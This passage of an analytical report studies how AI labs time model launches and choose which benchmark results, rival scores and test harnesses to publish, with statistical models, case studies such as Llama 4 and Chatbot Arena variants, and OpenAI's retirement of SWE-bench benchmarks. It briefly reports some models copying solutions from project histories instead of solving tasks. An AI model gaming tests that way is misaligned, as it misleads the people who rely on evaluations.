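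Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all launched models within three days in September 2026, which is harder to explain by chance. If launch dates were random, at the rates SLR-Eval found, four of the six developers would launch in the same three-day period about 0.06 times a year, or once in 16 years. This figure overstates how unusual the cluster was, because three labs launching on one day or five in a week would have seemed just as striking. But it is still a good reason to doubt that launches are both independent and evenly spread over time. Labs could be reacting to one another, or launches could be more common in some periods than in others.

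### The same hour

Launches minutes apart look much more suspicious than launches on the same day. If two labs launching on the same day each chose a random minute in an eight-hour window, they would launch within 15 minutes of each other about 6% of the time.

But labs don't choose launch times at random. If each makes half its launches at 10 a.m. Pacific time, the chance that two launches on the same day come within minutes of each other rises to at least 25%. If both always launch at 10 a.m., it is 100%. OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly both planned on 10 a.m. for their February launches. When two companies with that habit launch on the same date, a gap of only minutes adds almost no evidence that one timed its launch against the other.

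### Shared calendars

An even spread over 250 days is the wrong starting point for several reasons, most of which make coincidences more common.

Labs prefer some weekdays, and 10 of the 29 flagship launches were on a Thursday. If two labs launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, they would have 150 possible launch days instead of 250, and the expected number of same-day pairs would rise from 0.58 to 0.96. Film releases are even more concentrated. *Seasonality and Competition in Time* (Einav, 2002) found that studios released over 75% of films on a Friday, so it studied the choice of week and ignored the day.

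Conferences fix some launch dates long in advance. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* also lists launches by less prominent developers, including Amazon's Nova 2 and Mistral Large 3, which both launched on 2 December 2025. Amazon announced its models at its own annual conference, so the shared date doesn't show whether Amazon was watching Mistral.

Holidays can bunch launches into some weeks and leave few in others. The same list has four Chinese launches between 12 and 16 February 2026, just before the Lunar New Year. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this wave to labs competing for attention when the Chinese public is most active online, each knowing that the others will launch then too. The explanation is plausible for those companies, but the paper also includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the pattern, and American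 labs had much less reason to plan around the holiday.

Crowding of this kind can persist even when it costs the companies money. Einav (2010), in *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, concluded that American film releases were too clustered around big holiday weekends and that studios would earn more by moving some of them a week or two.

Launch rates also change. SwiftAlerts estimates that Anthropic's annual rate roughly tripled between 2023 and mid-2026. If two labs each launch four times in one year and 12 times in the next, treating the two years as one even period gives 16 × 16 ÷ 500, or 0.51 expected same-day pairs. Calculating each year separately and adding the results gives 0.64, a quarter more, because both labs' launches are concentrated in the same year.

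Shared hardware is the hardest of these causes to measure. Labs that receive the same new generation of chips in one quarter may finish training their next models around the same time, but outsiders seldom know when the chips arrived or when training ended.

### Shuffling the dates

A permutation test can handle many of these problems by comparing the real calendar with shuffled versions of itself. For AI launches, it could work like this:

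1. Decide which launches count, which date to use for each and how close counts as close, before looking at the gaps.
2. Count the close pairs between rivals.
3. Move each launch to a random date that the lab could plausibly have chosen, such as the same weekday within four weeks of the real date. Skip holidays, leave conference launches where they are, and keep a realistic gap between one lab's own launches.
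4. Count the close pairs again, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.

If only 2% of the shuffled calendars have as many close pairs as the real one, chance and the known calendar effects are a poor explanation for the number of close launches. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* used 5,000 random draws of business days in a similar way to test movements in bond yields.

The closest precedent again comes from the film industry. *Strategic Microscheduling of Movies* (Dürr, Engelstätter and Ward, 2017) compared the number of films released each week with 500 simulations in which studios chose weeks independently. The real calendar had more weeks with three to five new films than the simulations and fewer weeks with six or more, so studios seemed to be avoiding one another's releases.

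AI labs might do the same, and the shortage of close pairs before 2026 is consistent with that. A test should therefore look for too few close pairs as well as too many. It could still miss reactions if some labs seek out a rival's launch day while others avoid it, because the two habits would cancel out in the total.

The test also needs more launches than the industry has produced. If labs' reactions to rivals doubled the number of same-day pairs of launches among five labs with 12 launches each, the test would detect this in a year of data only about 60% of the time at the usual 5% threshold.

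It is also hard to choose how far to move the dates. If new chips lead several labs to finish models in the same two weeks, shuffling dates over four weeks breaks up that cluster, so launches with a shared cause look like reactions to each other. Shuffling within a single week preserves the cluster but hides any reaction that takes a few days or longer, as GPT-5.2 did.

### Launches that trigger launches

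A Hawkes process describes reaction directly. It is a statistical model in which one event temporarily raises the rate of others, and researchers have used it for earthquakes, epidemics and crime. In the standard form, which *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (2025) sets out, a lab's launch rate at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *s*)

Here μ is the lab's background rate, *s* is the date of each earlier launch, and φ is that launch's boost, which fades with time. The researcher estimates a separate boost for each pair of labs.

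For example, Northgate, the invented company, launches 12 times a year, so μ is 0.048 launches per working day. If a rival's launch adds 0.05 to this rate and the boost halves every three days, Northgate is about twice as likely as usual to launch straight after its rival. In total, the boost adds 0.05 × 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.22 launches, so roughly one rival launch in five would trigger an extra launch by Northgate.

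A company that brings a launch forward has one fewer model to launch later, but the standard Hawkes process treats the early launch as an extra one, with no later shortfall. In the standard process, a launch can also only make further launches more likely, so the process can't represent a lab that waits for a rival's news to die down.

Data are even scarcer here than for the permutation test. Five labs have 20 possible directions of influence, each with a size and a fading speed. With five background rates as well, the researcher would have to estimate 45 numbers from about 60 launches a year.

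*Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (Mossel and Sridhar, 2026) offers a simpler approach that allows background rates to change. It compares how often B follows shortly after A with how often A follows shortly after B. A one-way reaction should create a difference between the two, but a busy season should not, because it makes both orders more common by about the same amount.

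Their method has a blind spot when influence runs both ways. If A's launches raise B's rate by *w*<sub>B</sub> and B's launches raise A's rate by *w*<sub>A</sub>, the expected difference between the two counts is proportional to

*w*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>

Two equally busy labs that react equally to each other would therefore show no difference. Mossel and Sridhar solve this by also counting groups of three events, but in launch data, close groups of three are even rarer than close pairs.

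Neither a permutation test nor a Hawkes process can distinguish labs reacting to each other from labs responding to a shared cause that nobody has recorded. If two labs get the same chips in March and both launch in June, the shuffled calendars will have fewer close pairs than the real one and the Hawkes process will have a positive boost, even if neither lab looked at the other's plans.

Companies can also respond together to outside news. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) shows how this could happen with corporate disclosures. Investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so the manager can stay silent. Acharya explains in a summary with the same title that disclosure is irreversible, so managers can benefit from waiting in case good market news lifts the share price further. Bad market news removes that hope and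 can lead several companies to disclose at once, while good market news slows disclosure.

A model launch is different because it earns revenue as well as revealing information. But a lab with a finished, unexciting model might also wait for a better moment and release it once a setback makes waiting pointless. If so, launches would bunch after news that makes labs look weak but not after news that makes them look strong. Holidays and chip deliveries would not produce that asymmetry, so it would be worth testing for.

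### Order, original dates and late changes

The same lab repeatedly launching second is stronger evidence of deliberate timing than closeness alone. Suppose two equally busy labs launched within a week of each other 11 times, and the same lab came second in nine of them. If either order were equally likely, a particular lab would come second at least nine times only about 3% of the time. The real record provides much less evidence. In the three 2026 cases where closeness is the only evidence, OpenAI launched two, seven and eight days after Anthropic. Chance alone would put OpenAI second in all three one time in eight, and the table includes these cases because they looked reactive.

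The order of launches can also mislead. A lab that always gets its chips a few weeks late will tend to launch after its rivals, even if it isn't reacting to them. Because launches are hard to keep secret, a lab can also react to a rival's plans and launch first, as Anthropic may have done in February. According to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026), people online were speculating on 18 August that Anthropic was testing Claude Fable 5.1 on some accounts, two weeks before the model's release. A rival could have used that warning to launch first.

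Knowing the date a company originally planned solves more of these problems. The company sets that date using what it already knows about weekdays, conferences, holidays and chip deliveries, so a later change must come from something it learned afterwards. Film studios publish their planned release dates, so Einav could track the schedules of almost 1,900 films. More than 60% changed date at least once, and three quarters of the changes moved the release by a month or less.

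Einav argued that most of the changes were strategic, partly because films moved earlier about as often as later, whereas production problems mostly cause delays. When a studio replaced a specific date with a vague one, he treated the change as a production problem. *Titanic*, for instance, went from 4 July 1997 to "Summer 1997" and finally to 19 December. Dürr and colleagues compared the competition on the original and final dates. Studios were more likely to abandon a week with strong competition, and the films they moved earned about $6 million more than they would have on the original date.

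The direction of a change matters for AI models too. Technical faults, safety concerns and government reviews usually delay launches, so there are fewer innocent explanations for moving one earlier. There are fewer still for a last-minute change, because by then the company is more likely to have learned that a rival is about to publish than to have learned something new about its own model.

Labs rarely announce exact dates in advance, so evidence that an AI launch date changed comes mostly from leaks. Einav could also count the films that kept their dates, but reporters have little reason to write about an AI launch that happened on the planned day. Leaks can therefore show that a particular launch moved, but not what share of launches move.

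## Choosing which results to publish

Selective reporting, like reactive launches, is hard to study because outsiders see what a company did but not the alternatives it rejected. Researchers can still count the benchmarks that developers report and calculate how much a choice of benchmarks could flatter a model. Evidence about private testing has also come out in a few cases.

### The benchmarks in 139 announcements

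*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) has the largest count of benchmarks in model announcements. It covers every benchmark found in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and four Chinese developers. Of the 139 models, 112 had at least one benchmark in their announcement, and there were 231 different benchmarks in total.

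Most of these benchmarks cannot be used to compare one company's launch page with another's, because 146 of the 231 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Even the most common, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter.

Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and its creators present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has listed it as "text". A reader who sees a high score for "reasoning" may therefore be looking at a coding result.

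This is good evidence that benchmark reporting is fragmented, but not that any developer hid a bad score. Baack and colleagues looked only at published announcements, so they could not see withheld results. They write that the published benchmarks are "unlikely to reflect the full internal evaluation suite". That is almost certainly true, but they take the claim from earlier research, and a company can run more tests than it publishes without using the scores to decide which to publish.

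Fragmentation also has ordinary causes. The sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests from a chatbot. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them.

The study has other limits. It covers one year, so it cannot show whether developers have become more selective. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the others reviewed the assignments. Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, part of one of the companies in the sample. The most important limit for judging selection is that the count excludes system cards and technical papers. If a developer left a weak score out of its announcement but published it in the system card, the benchmark would still look absent.

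### Tests that developers write themselves

Developers wrote all or part of 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models. OpenAI used ten of its own. About 53% of the 36 came out in 2025, compared with 28% of all benchmarks in the sample, which suggests the practice is growing.

Whoever designs a benchmark can favour a model by choosing which tasks to include. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Two models each solve half of all tasks of some kind, but the benchmark contains only tasks that the first solves and the second fails. The first then scores 100% and the second zero, although they are equally able.

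This can happen without any intent to mislead. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, kept only questions that five models had failed. Those five were therefore at a disadvantage against any later model. A developer creates the same effect when it builds a test from its old model's failures, because its new model can hardly do worse.

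Developers can also pay for a test that somebody else writes. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it promoted the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, that the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This doesn't show that the o3 score was wrong, but readers on launch day would have judged it differently if they had known who paid for the test.

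Developers have good reasons to write their own tests. Public benchmarks become too easy, and their answers leak into training data. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks to avoid such leaks and gives its GDPval test as an example, although it left GDPval out of the GPT-6 Astra launch.

### How much selection can do

Suppose that Northgate, the invented company, has tested its new model and a rival's on 20 benchmarks. It wants to print a table of six in which its model wins every row, so it needs at least six wins. If the benchmarks are independent and Northgate's model wins each with probability *p*, its chance of getting them is

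1 − Σ C(20, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>20 − *k*</sup>, summing over *k* from 0 to 5

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* benchmarks from 20. If the models are equally good, *p* is 0.5 and the chance is 98%. Northgate would win ten benchmarks on average, so it would usually have more wins than it needed.

Northgate could often publish the same table of six wins even if its model were weaker than the rival's. A model that wins each benchmark with probability 0.35 has a 75% chance of winning at least six out of 20, and a 98% chance of winning at least six out of 30. Every score in the table could be accurate, and the rival could publish its own accurate table of six wins from the same tests.

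Selecting which results to publish therefore removes most of the information that winning every published benchmark would otherwise provide. Suppose a reader thinks Northgate's model is equally likely to be as good as the rival (with probability *p* = 0.5 of winning each benchmark) or weaker (*p* = 0.35). If Northgate named six benchmarks in advance and won them all, the reader should raise the probability that the models are equal from 50% to 89%. If Northgate instead ran 20 and published six wins, that probability should rise only to 56%.

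Scores on real benchmarks are correlated. A model that does well on one coding test will usually do well on another, so five coding tests offer less choice than five unrelated tests. One way to represent this is to treat Northgate's margin on each benchmark as the sum of a part shared by all 20 and a part specific to that benchmark. The larger the shared part, the higher the correlation between margins.

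| Correlation between margins | Chance of six wins, evenly matched models | Chance of six wins, weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 98% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 52% |
| 1 (one model wins everything) | 50% | 35% |

The middle figure for evenly matched models assumes a correlation of 0.5, which makes every number of wins from 0 to 20 equally likely. Of those 21 outcomes, 15 include at least six wins.

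Correlation makes a flattering table harder to produce but hardly more informative. After seeing six wins selected from 20, the same reader should put the probability that the models are equal at 58% if the correlation is 0.5 and 59% if it is 1.

Because scores on similar benchmarks are correlated, another mainstream coding test will probably repeat the result of the last one, while an unusual benchmark may give a different result. A company that wanted to flatter its model would therefore do best to try a wide range of obscure tests. The many benchmarks that only one developer uses are consistent with this strategy, but equally consistent with the ordinary causes of fragmentation.

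These figures show that companies have the opportunity to publish results selectively, but they don't always do so. OpenAI published some benchmark results in which GPT-6 Astra scored below rival models, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting.

### Making a method look best by choosing datasets

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured the same effect with real forecasting results. The researchers tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, on subjects such as tourism, traffic and retail sales, then looked for small sets of datasets that would make each method look as good as possible.

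Choosing which four datasets to report, a typical number for papers in the field, could make 46% of the methods look like the best and 77% look like one of the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Reporting six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three.

Erratic methods gained the most from selection because they had more extreme successes to choose from. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth depending on the dataset, but a researcher could present Informer as the best method by choosing five datasets, or TCN by choosing six. On such sets, both ranked above NHITS, one of the two best methods overall. An AI model with uneven abilities would have the same advantage over a consistently good one.

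Roque and colleagues show what a researcher could do with these datasets, but do not accuse anyone of doing it. They use "cherry-picking" for both random and deliberate choices, because a small set can mislead readers even if nobody picked it for its results.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a more extreme demonstration, using a deliberately silly method invented for comparing data series. The method discards the first quarter of each series and measures the distance between the rest. It was no improvement across all the datasets in the archive, but it beat the standard method on all 20 that the researchers chose to report. The paper adds that outsiders have essentially no way of knowing whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

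### Choosing among versions of a model

A company can also keep the benchmark fixed and choose among versions of its model. Developers normally finish training with several candidates that are good at slightly different things, and must pick one to release. If they pick the one with the highest measured score, that score will usually overstate the model's ability, because it was probably due partly to luck.

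The effect grows with the number of versions and the measurement noise, though most of the increase comes from the first few versions. If *N* versions are equally good and the noise follows a normal distribution, the best score is on average above the true level by about 0.6 standard deviations for *N* = 2, 1.5 for *N* = 10, 2.0 for *N* = 27 and 2.2 for *N* = 50.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of testing on Chatbot Arena, then the most influential public ranking of AI models. Users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena converts the votes into scores, and voters should prefer a model with a 20-point lead about 53% of the time.

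Some of the anonymous models were private variants, unreleased versions whose scores the Arena did not publish. Singh and colleagues collected votes and answers from the site between January and March 2025, and identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta tested its variants leading up to the release of Llama 4. It had another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for image understanding, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

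To see what a company could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Publishing only the higher score would have moved a company up several places in either case, even though the scores of the identical copies differed only by chance.

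The researchers also simulated the effect of testing more variants, but these results are less convincing. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena's *Our Response* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the size of the gain. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

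Arena also argued that the identical copies had scores within each other's margins of error. This is correct, but it does not refute the main argument, because a lab that publishes only its highest score benefits from random variation within those margins. The margins were about ±21 points. If they were 95% intervals, the standard deviation of the noise was about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 22 points. Arena's own figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, and so a gain of about 10. Either gain is much smaller than 100 points, but large enough to change a close ranking.

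Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best one partly benefits users. Suppose the noise and the variants' true scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 variants would then measure about 28 points above the average variant, with about 14 points due to better quality and 14 to luck. Arena is therefore right that testing helps companies find better models, but the published score would still overstate how much better the chosen model was.

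Arena's strongest reply was that the boost from luck disappears as users cast new votes after the release. How quickly depends on how Arena treats the old votes. If it keeps them and gives each vote equal weight, an 11-point bias from 3,000 early votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 new ones, and it would take 27,000 new votes to bring it down to about one point. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena promised to label the score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. But a company can put the score on its launch page on the first day, before there are any new votes.

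Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice predates 2025. A Google model reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and a different Google model retook first place the next day. The researchers argue that Google could hardly have done this without testing several versions at once. Having tested versions ready would also let a company respond to a rival overnight, but these dates alone don't show that Google did so.

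Private variants also show a company what Arena users ask. With three variants instead of one, Singh and colleagues increased the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained models with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test in the style of the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

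Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and the Arena was defending its reputation. The two sides also disagree about who could run private tests. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. The Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine variants for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

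But equal access would not solve the selection problem. In its first reply, the Arena stressed that it published a score only for the model a company released, so companies couldn't just report their highest score from testing. Willison was disappointed, because a company could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the others unpublished. Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to something like three variants at a time. With three equally good variants, luck would raise the highest score by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, less than half the gain with 27.

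### Llama 4

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company choosing among versions. One of its models, Maverick, went straight to second place on the Arena. Users were confused because they found it worse than models ranked below it. The likely explanation, which TechCrunch reported at the time and *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats, is that the version on the Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one users could get.

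This goes further than testing 27 versions and releasing the winner. In that case, customers at least get the model that received the published score, even if luck made that score somewhat too high. Maverick's customers got a different model from the one that was ranked. New votes could not correct the ranking as long as users were voting on the special version.

Testing 27 variants gave Meta many chances to select a high score, and the Maverick ranking is consistent with its having done so. But Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they could not show that Meta picked the highest. Meta may have used some of the 27 to compare training methods or to develop smaller models.

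In an interview with the Financial Times as he was leaving to start his own company, Yann LeCun admitted that Meta had fudged the results, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account agrees with what outsiders had already found, and it reflected poorly on a company where he had spent more than a decade. His departure and new company may still have given him reasons to criticise Meta.

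LeCun said the team used different models for different benchmarks, which is another kind of selection. Suppose Northgate has five equally good versions of Alder 3, and their scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of two points. If it publishes the best score on each benchmark, the published scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. No single version would achieve all of those scores, so customers could not buy a model that does.

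None of this shows whether other companies have done the same. *The Benchmark Trap* treats the Llama 4 case as a warning sign but concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard and perhaps impossible to prove.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

A lab may leave out a benchmark because it no longer measures models' abilities well. The most detailed public argument for dropping one is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026. The case is unusual because OpenAI had created the benchmark itself.

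SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and passes if its own fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from an older, flawed benchmark, and three experts checked each one. SWE-bench Verified soon became a standard measure of coding ability on launch pages.

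By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were the cause, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

Some hidden tests were too narrow. In one problem, they required a function called `get_annotation`, although the description never mentioned it, so a model could fix the bug perfectly and still fail. Other tests were too broad and checked for fixes to bugs that the description had left out.

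About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. If no model could pass any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the existing record. Score differences between the best models would then mean very little.

OpenAI also found that some of the answers had been in models' training data. It used GPT-5 to prompt its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with questions about the problems. All three reproduced details of some problems or their original solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Its written reasoning on one of them included information it had learned in training about a later version of the software.

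OpenAI therefore stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. Less than five months later, on 8 July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review had found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers had found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

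That last figure supports OpenAI's case. If 30% of the tasks were broken and no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 70%. Models must have passed some broken tasks, either because the hidden tests were too lenient or because the models guessed or knew what the tests required.

### A good reason or a convenient one

OpenAI's evidence is detailed, but both announcements drew suspicion. In February, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raised a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open-source ones, look better than they are. In July, OpenAI withdrew its advice one day before it opened GPT-5.6 to the public, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported the two events together.

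In China, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) made the accusation more bluntly. Its headline accused OpenAI of a double standard for rejecting a coding benchmark it had once promoted, just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook it there. The headline also quoted users saying that OpenAI was changing the exam because it could not bear to lose.

The order of events gives OpenAI a motive, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI acted on that motive. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, so the audit had probably begun before Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI. OpenAI could still have timed the publication, just as a company can time the launch of a finished model.

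Agreement from Artificial Analysis is better evidence because it had no model of its own to protect. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI acted, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks.

The February announcement also helps OpenAI's case because it reported a fault that affected OpenAI's own model as well as its rivals'. A company looking for an excuse would have preferred a fault that affected only its competitors. OpenAI also admitted a mistake when it withdrew the advice it had given in February, which is awkward for a company whatever its scores are.

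But a real fault in a benchmark doesn't prove that a developer dropped it for that reason, because developers often keep using faulty benchmarks. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the announcements' references to that benchmark came after the FutureHouse report. If a company drops faulty benchmarks only when it is losing on them, its choices depend on the results, even if its criticisms are true.

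Rescoring both models without the broken tasks would be a more direct check. Alder 3 scored 51% on the 200 office tasks in DeskWork, and Birch 2 scored 60%. Suppose Northgate correctly says that 60 of the tasks are broken and gives that as its reason for leaving DeskWork out. If Alder 3 passes 91 of the other 140 tasks and Birch 2 passes 105, their scores become 65% and 75%. Alder 3 would then be ten points behind instead of nine, so the broken tasks would not explain the loss.

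Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes making this kind of evidence standard. Under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", benchmark maintainers would publish audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI published much of this in February, but its announcement did not compare models on the sound problems alone.

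The way a benchmark is cleaned can also favor one model. OpenAI's February audit covered only problems that its own o3 model had trouble solving. This finds unfair tests efficiently, because a problem that a strong model keeps failing is more likely to be broken. But removing only those problems would raise o3's score more than the score of a rival that failed different ones. It would also keep any problem that o3 passed because the tests were too lenient. Auditing every problem, or the problems that any of several companies' models had failed, would produce a fair subset.

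The best evidence would be a choice of benchmarks that the company made before it knew the scores. Northgate could publish its list while Alder 3 was still in training, then report every result at launch and explain any omission. If it didn't want rivals to see the list, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and release the file on launch day, so anyone could check that the list had not changed. Northgate could still drop a benchmark that turned out to be broken, but readers would know which one was missing and could ask for the score.

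## Choosing the rival model and the test settings

Even if Northgate, the invented company, committed to its benchmarks months ahead and published every result, it would still have to choose whether to compare its model with Birch 2 or another of its rival's models, whose scores to use, and how to run any tests of its own. Those choices can turn a loss into a win even when every number in the table is accurate.

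### Where a rival's score comes from

A company can copy a rival's score from the rival's own page, take it from a public leaderboard, or run the test itself through the rival's public service. Many launch tables mix these methods. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methods note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, is unusually clear about which method Google used for each test. By default, Google copied rivals' self-reported scores at the highest reasoning setting available. It took rivals' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from the public leaderboard, and ran every model itself on MRCR v2, a test that uses long documents.

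Copying a rival's published score takes little work, and the rival can hardly object to its own number, but the rival also chose the test settings. On SWE-Bench Pro, Google averaged five runs of Gemini in an internal version of its own harness and compared the result with scores that other companies had produced in theirs. OpenAI noted under its GPT-6 Astra table that Claude's BenchCAD scores reflected three modifications to the test, which Anthropic had described in its system card. A lab can also only copy scores for benchmarks the rival chose to report. If the rival has published nothing for its newest model, the lab can only copy an older model's score.

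A leaderboard has the advantage of applying the same rules to everyone on it. But it may lag a launch by days, and it often has several entries for one model, so a company can still choose among them.

A company that tests a rival's model itself needs access to it and has to choose an effort level, a harness, a time limit and what to do when the model refuses to answer. OpenAI did this for HealthBench Professional, a medical test. It used its own GPT-5.4 to grade Claude's answers, and when Fable 5.1 refused a question, it let Anthropic's Opus 5 answer instead. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that rivals' scores usually come from leaderboards and that OpenAI doesn't run those tests, so HealthBench Professional was an exception. OpenAI later raised Fable 5.1's published score on the test from 56.6% to 58.1%.

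Sometimes a company has to test rival models itself. According to *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google DeepMind tested rivals through their official services on the 2025 International Math Olympiad and Codeforces programming problems because no reported or leaderboard scores were available.

Time limits can easily skew a comparison. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of Anthropic's testing, a model that responds slowly completes fewer steps within the limit, so its score partly depends on the speed of the service that day. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% under the normal limits and 75.3% with corrected tasks and about four times as much time. OpenAI had reported 75.1%. Anthropic reasonably left Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the longer test because it could not reproduce earlier results.

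Scores can also change after a launch. Forlini found that OpenAI first gave Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, then 78%, then 83%. A later version of the page showed 87.8% again. The 78% figure doubled Astra's lead for a few hours on launch day. All three scores fit a test of 41 problems to within a tenth of a point, so the ten-point swing is probably a difference of four problems. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance.

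### One model, several scores

The harness alone can decide which model comes first. The leaderboard that Terminal-Bench publishes for version 2.1 includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 twice each, once in their makers' own harnesses (Codex CLI and Claude Code) and once in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's creators. A company that picked one entry for each model could print any of these rows:

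| Harness for GPT-5.5 | Harness for Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Claude Code | 83.4% | 83.1% | GPT-5.5 by 0.3 |
| Terminus 2 | Terminus 2 | 78.2% | 80.4% | Fable 5 by 2.2 |
| Codex CLI | Terminus 2 | 83.4% | 80.4% | GPT-5.5 by 3.0 |
| Terminus 2 | Claude Code | 78.2% | 83.1% | Fable 5 by 4.9 |

Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so most of these leads could be noise. The last two rows are still the most concerning, because only one of the two models was tested in its own developer's harness.

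OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5 on this benchmark was higher still, at 88.0%. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) points out that Anthropic's system card listed the same model at 81% to 83% on the harness that Anthropic used for Claude. Anthropic reported 84.3% for Fable 5. GPT-5.5 therefore leads by almost four points if each company's figure for its own model is used, but trails slightly if both figures come from Anthropic.

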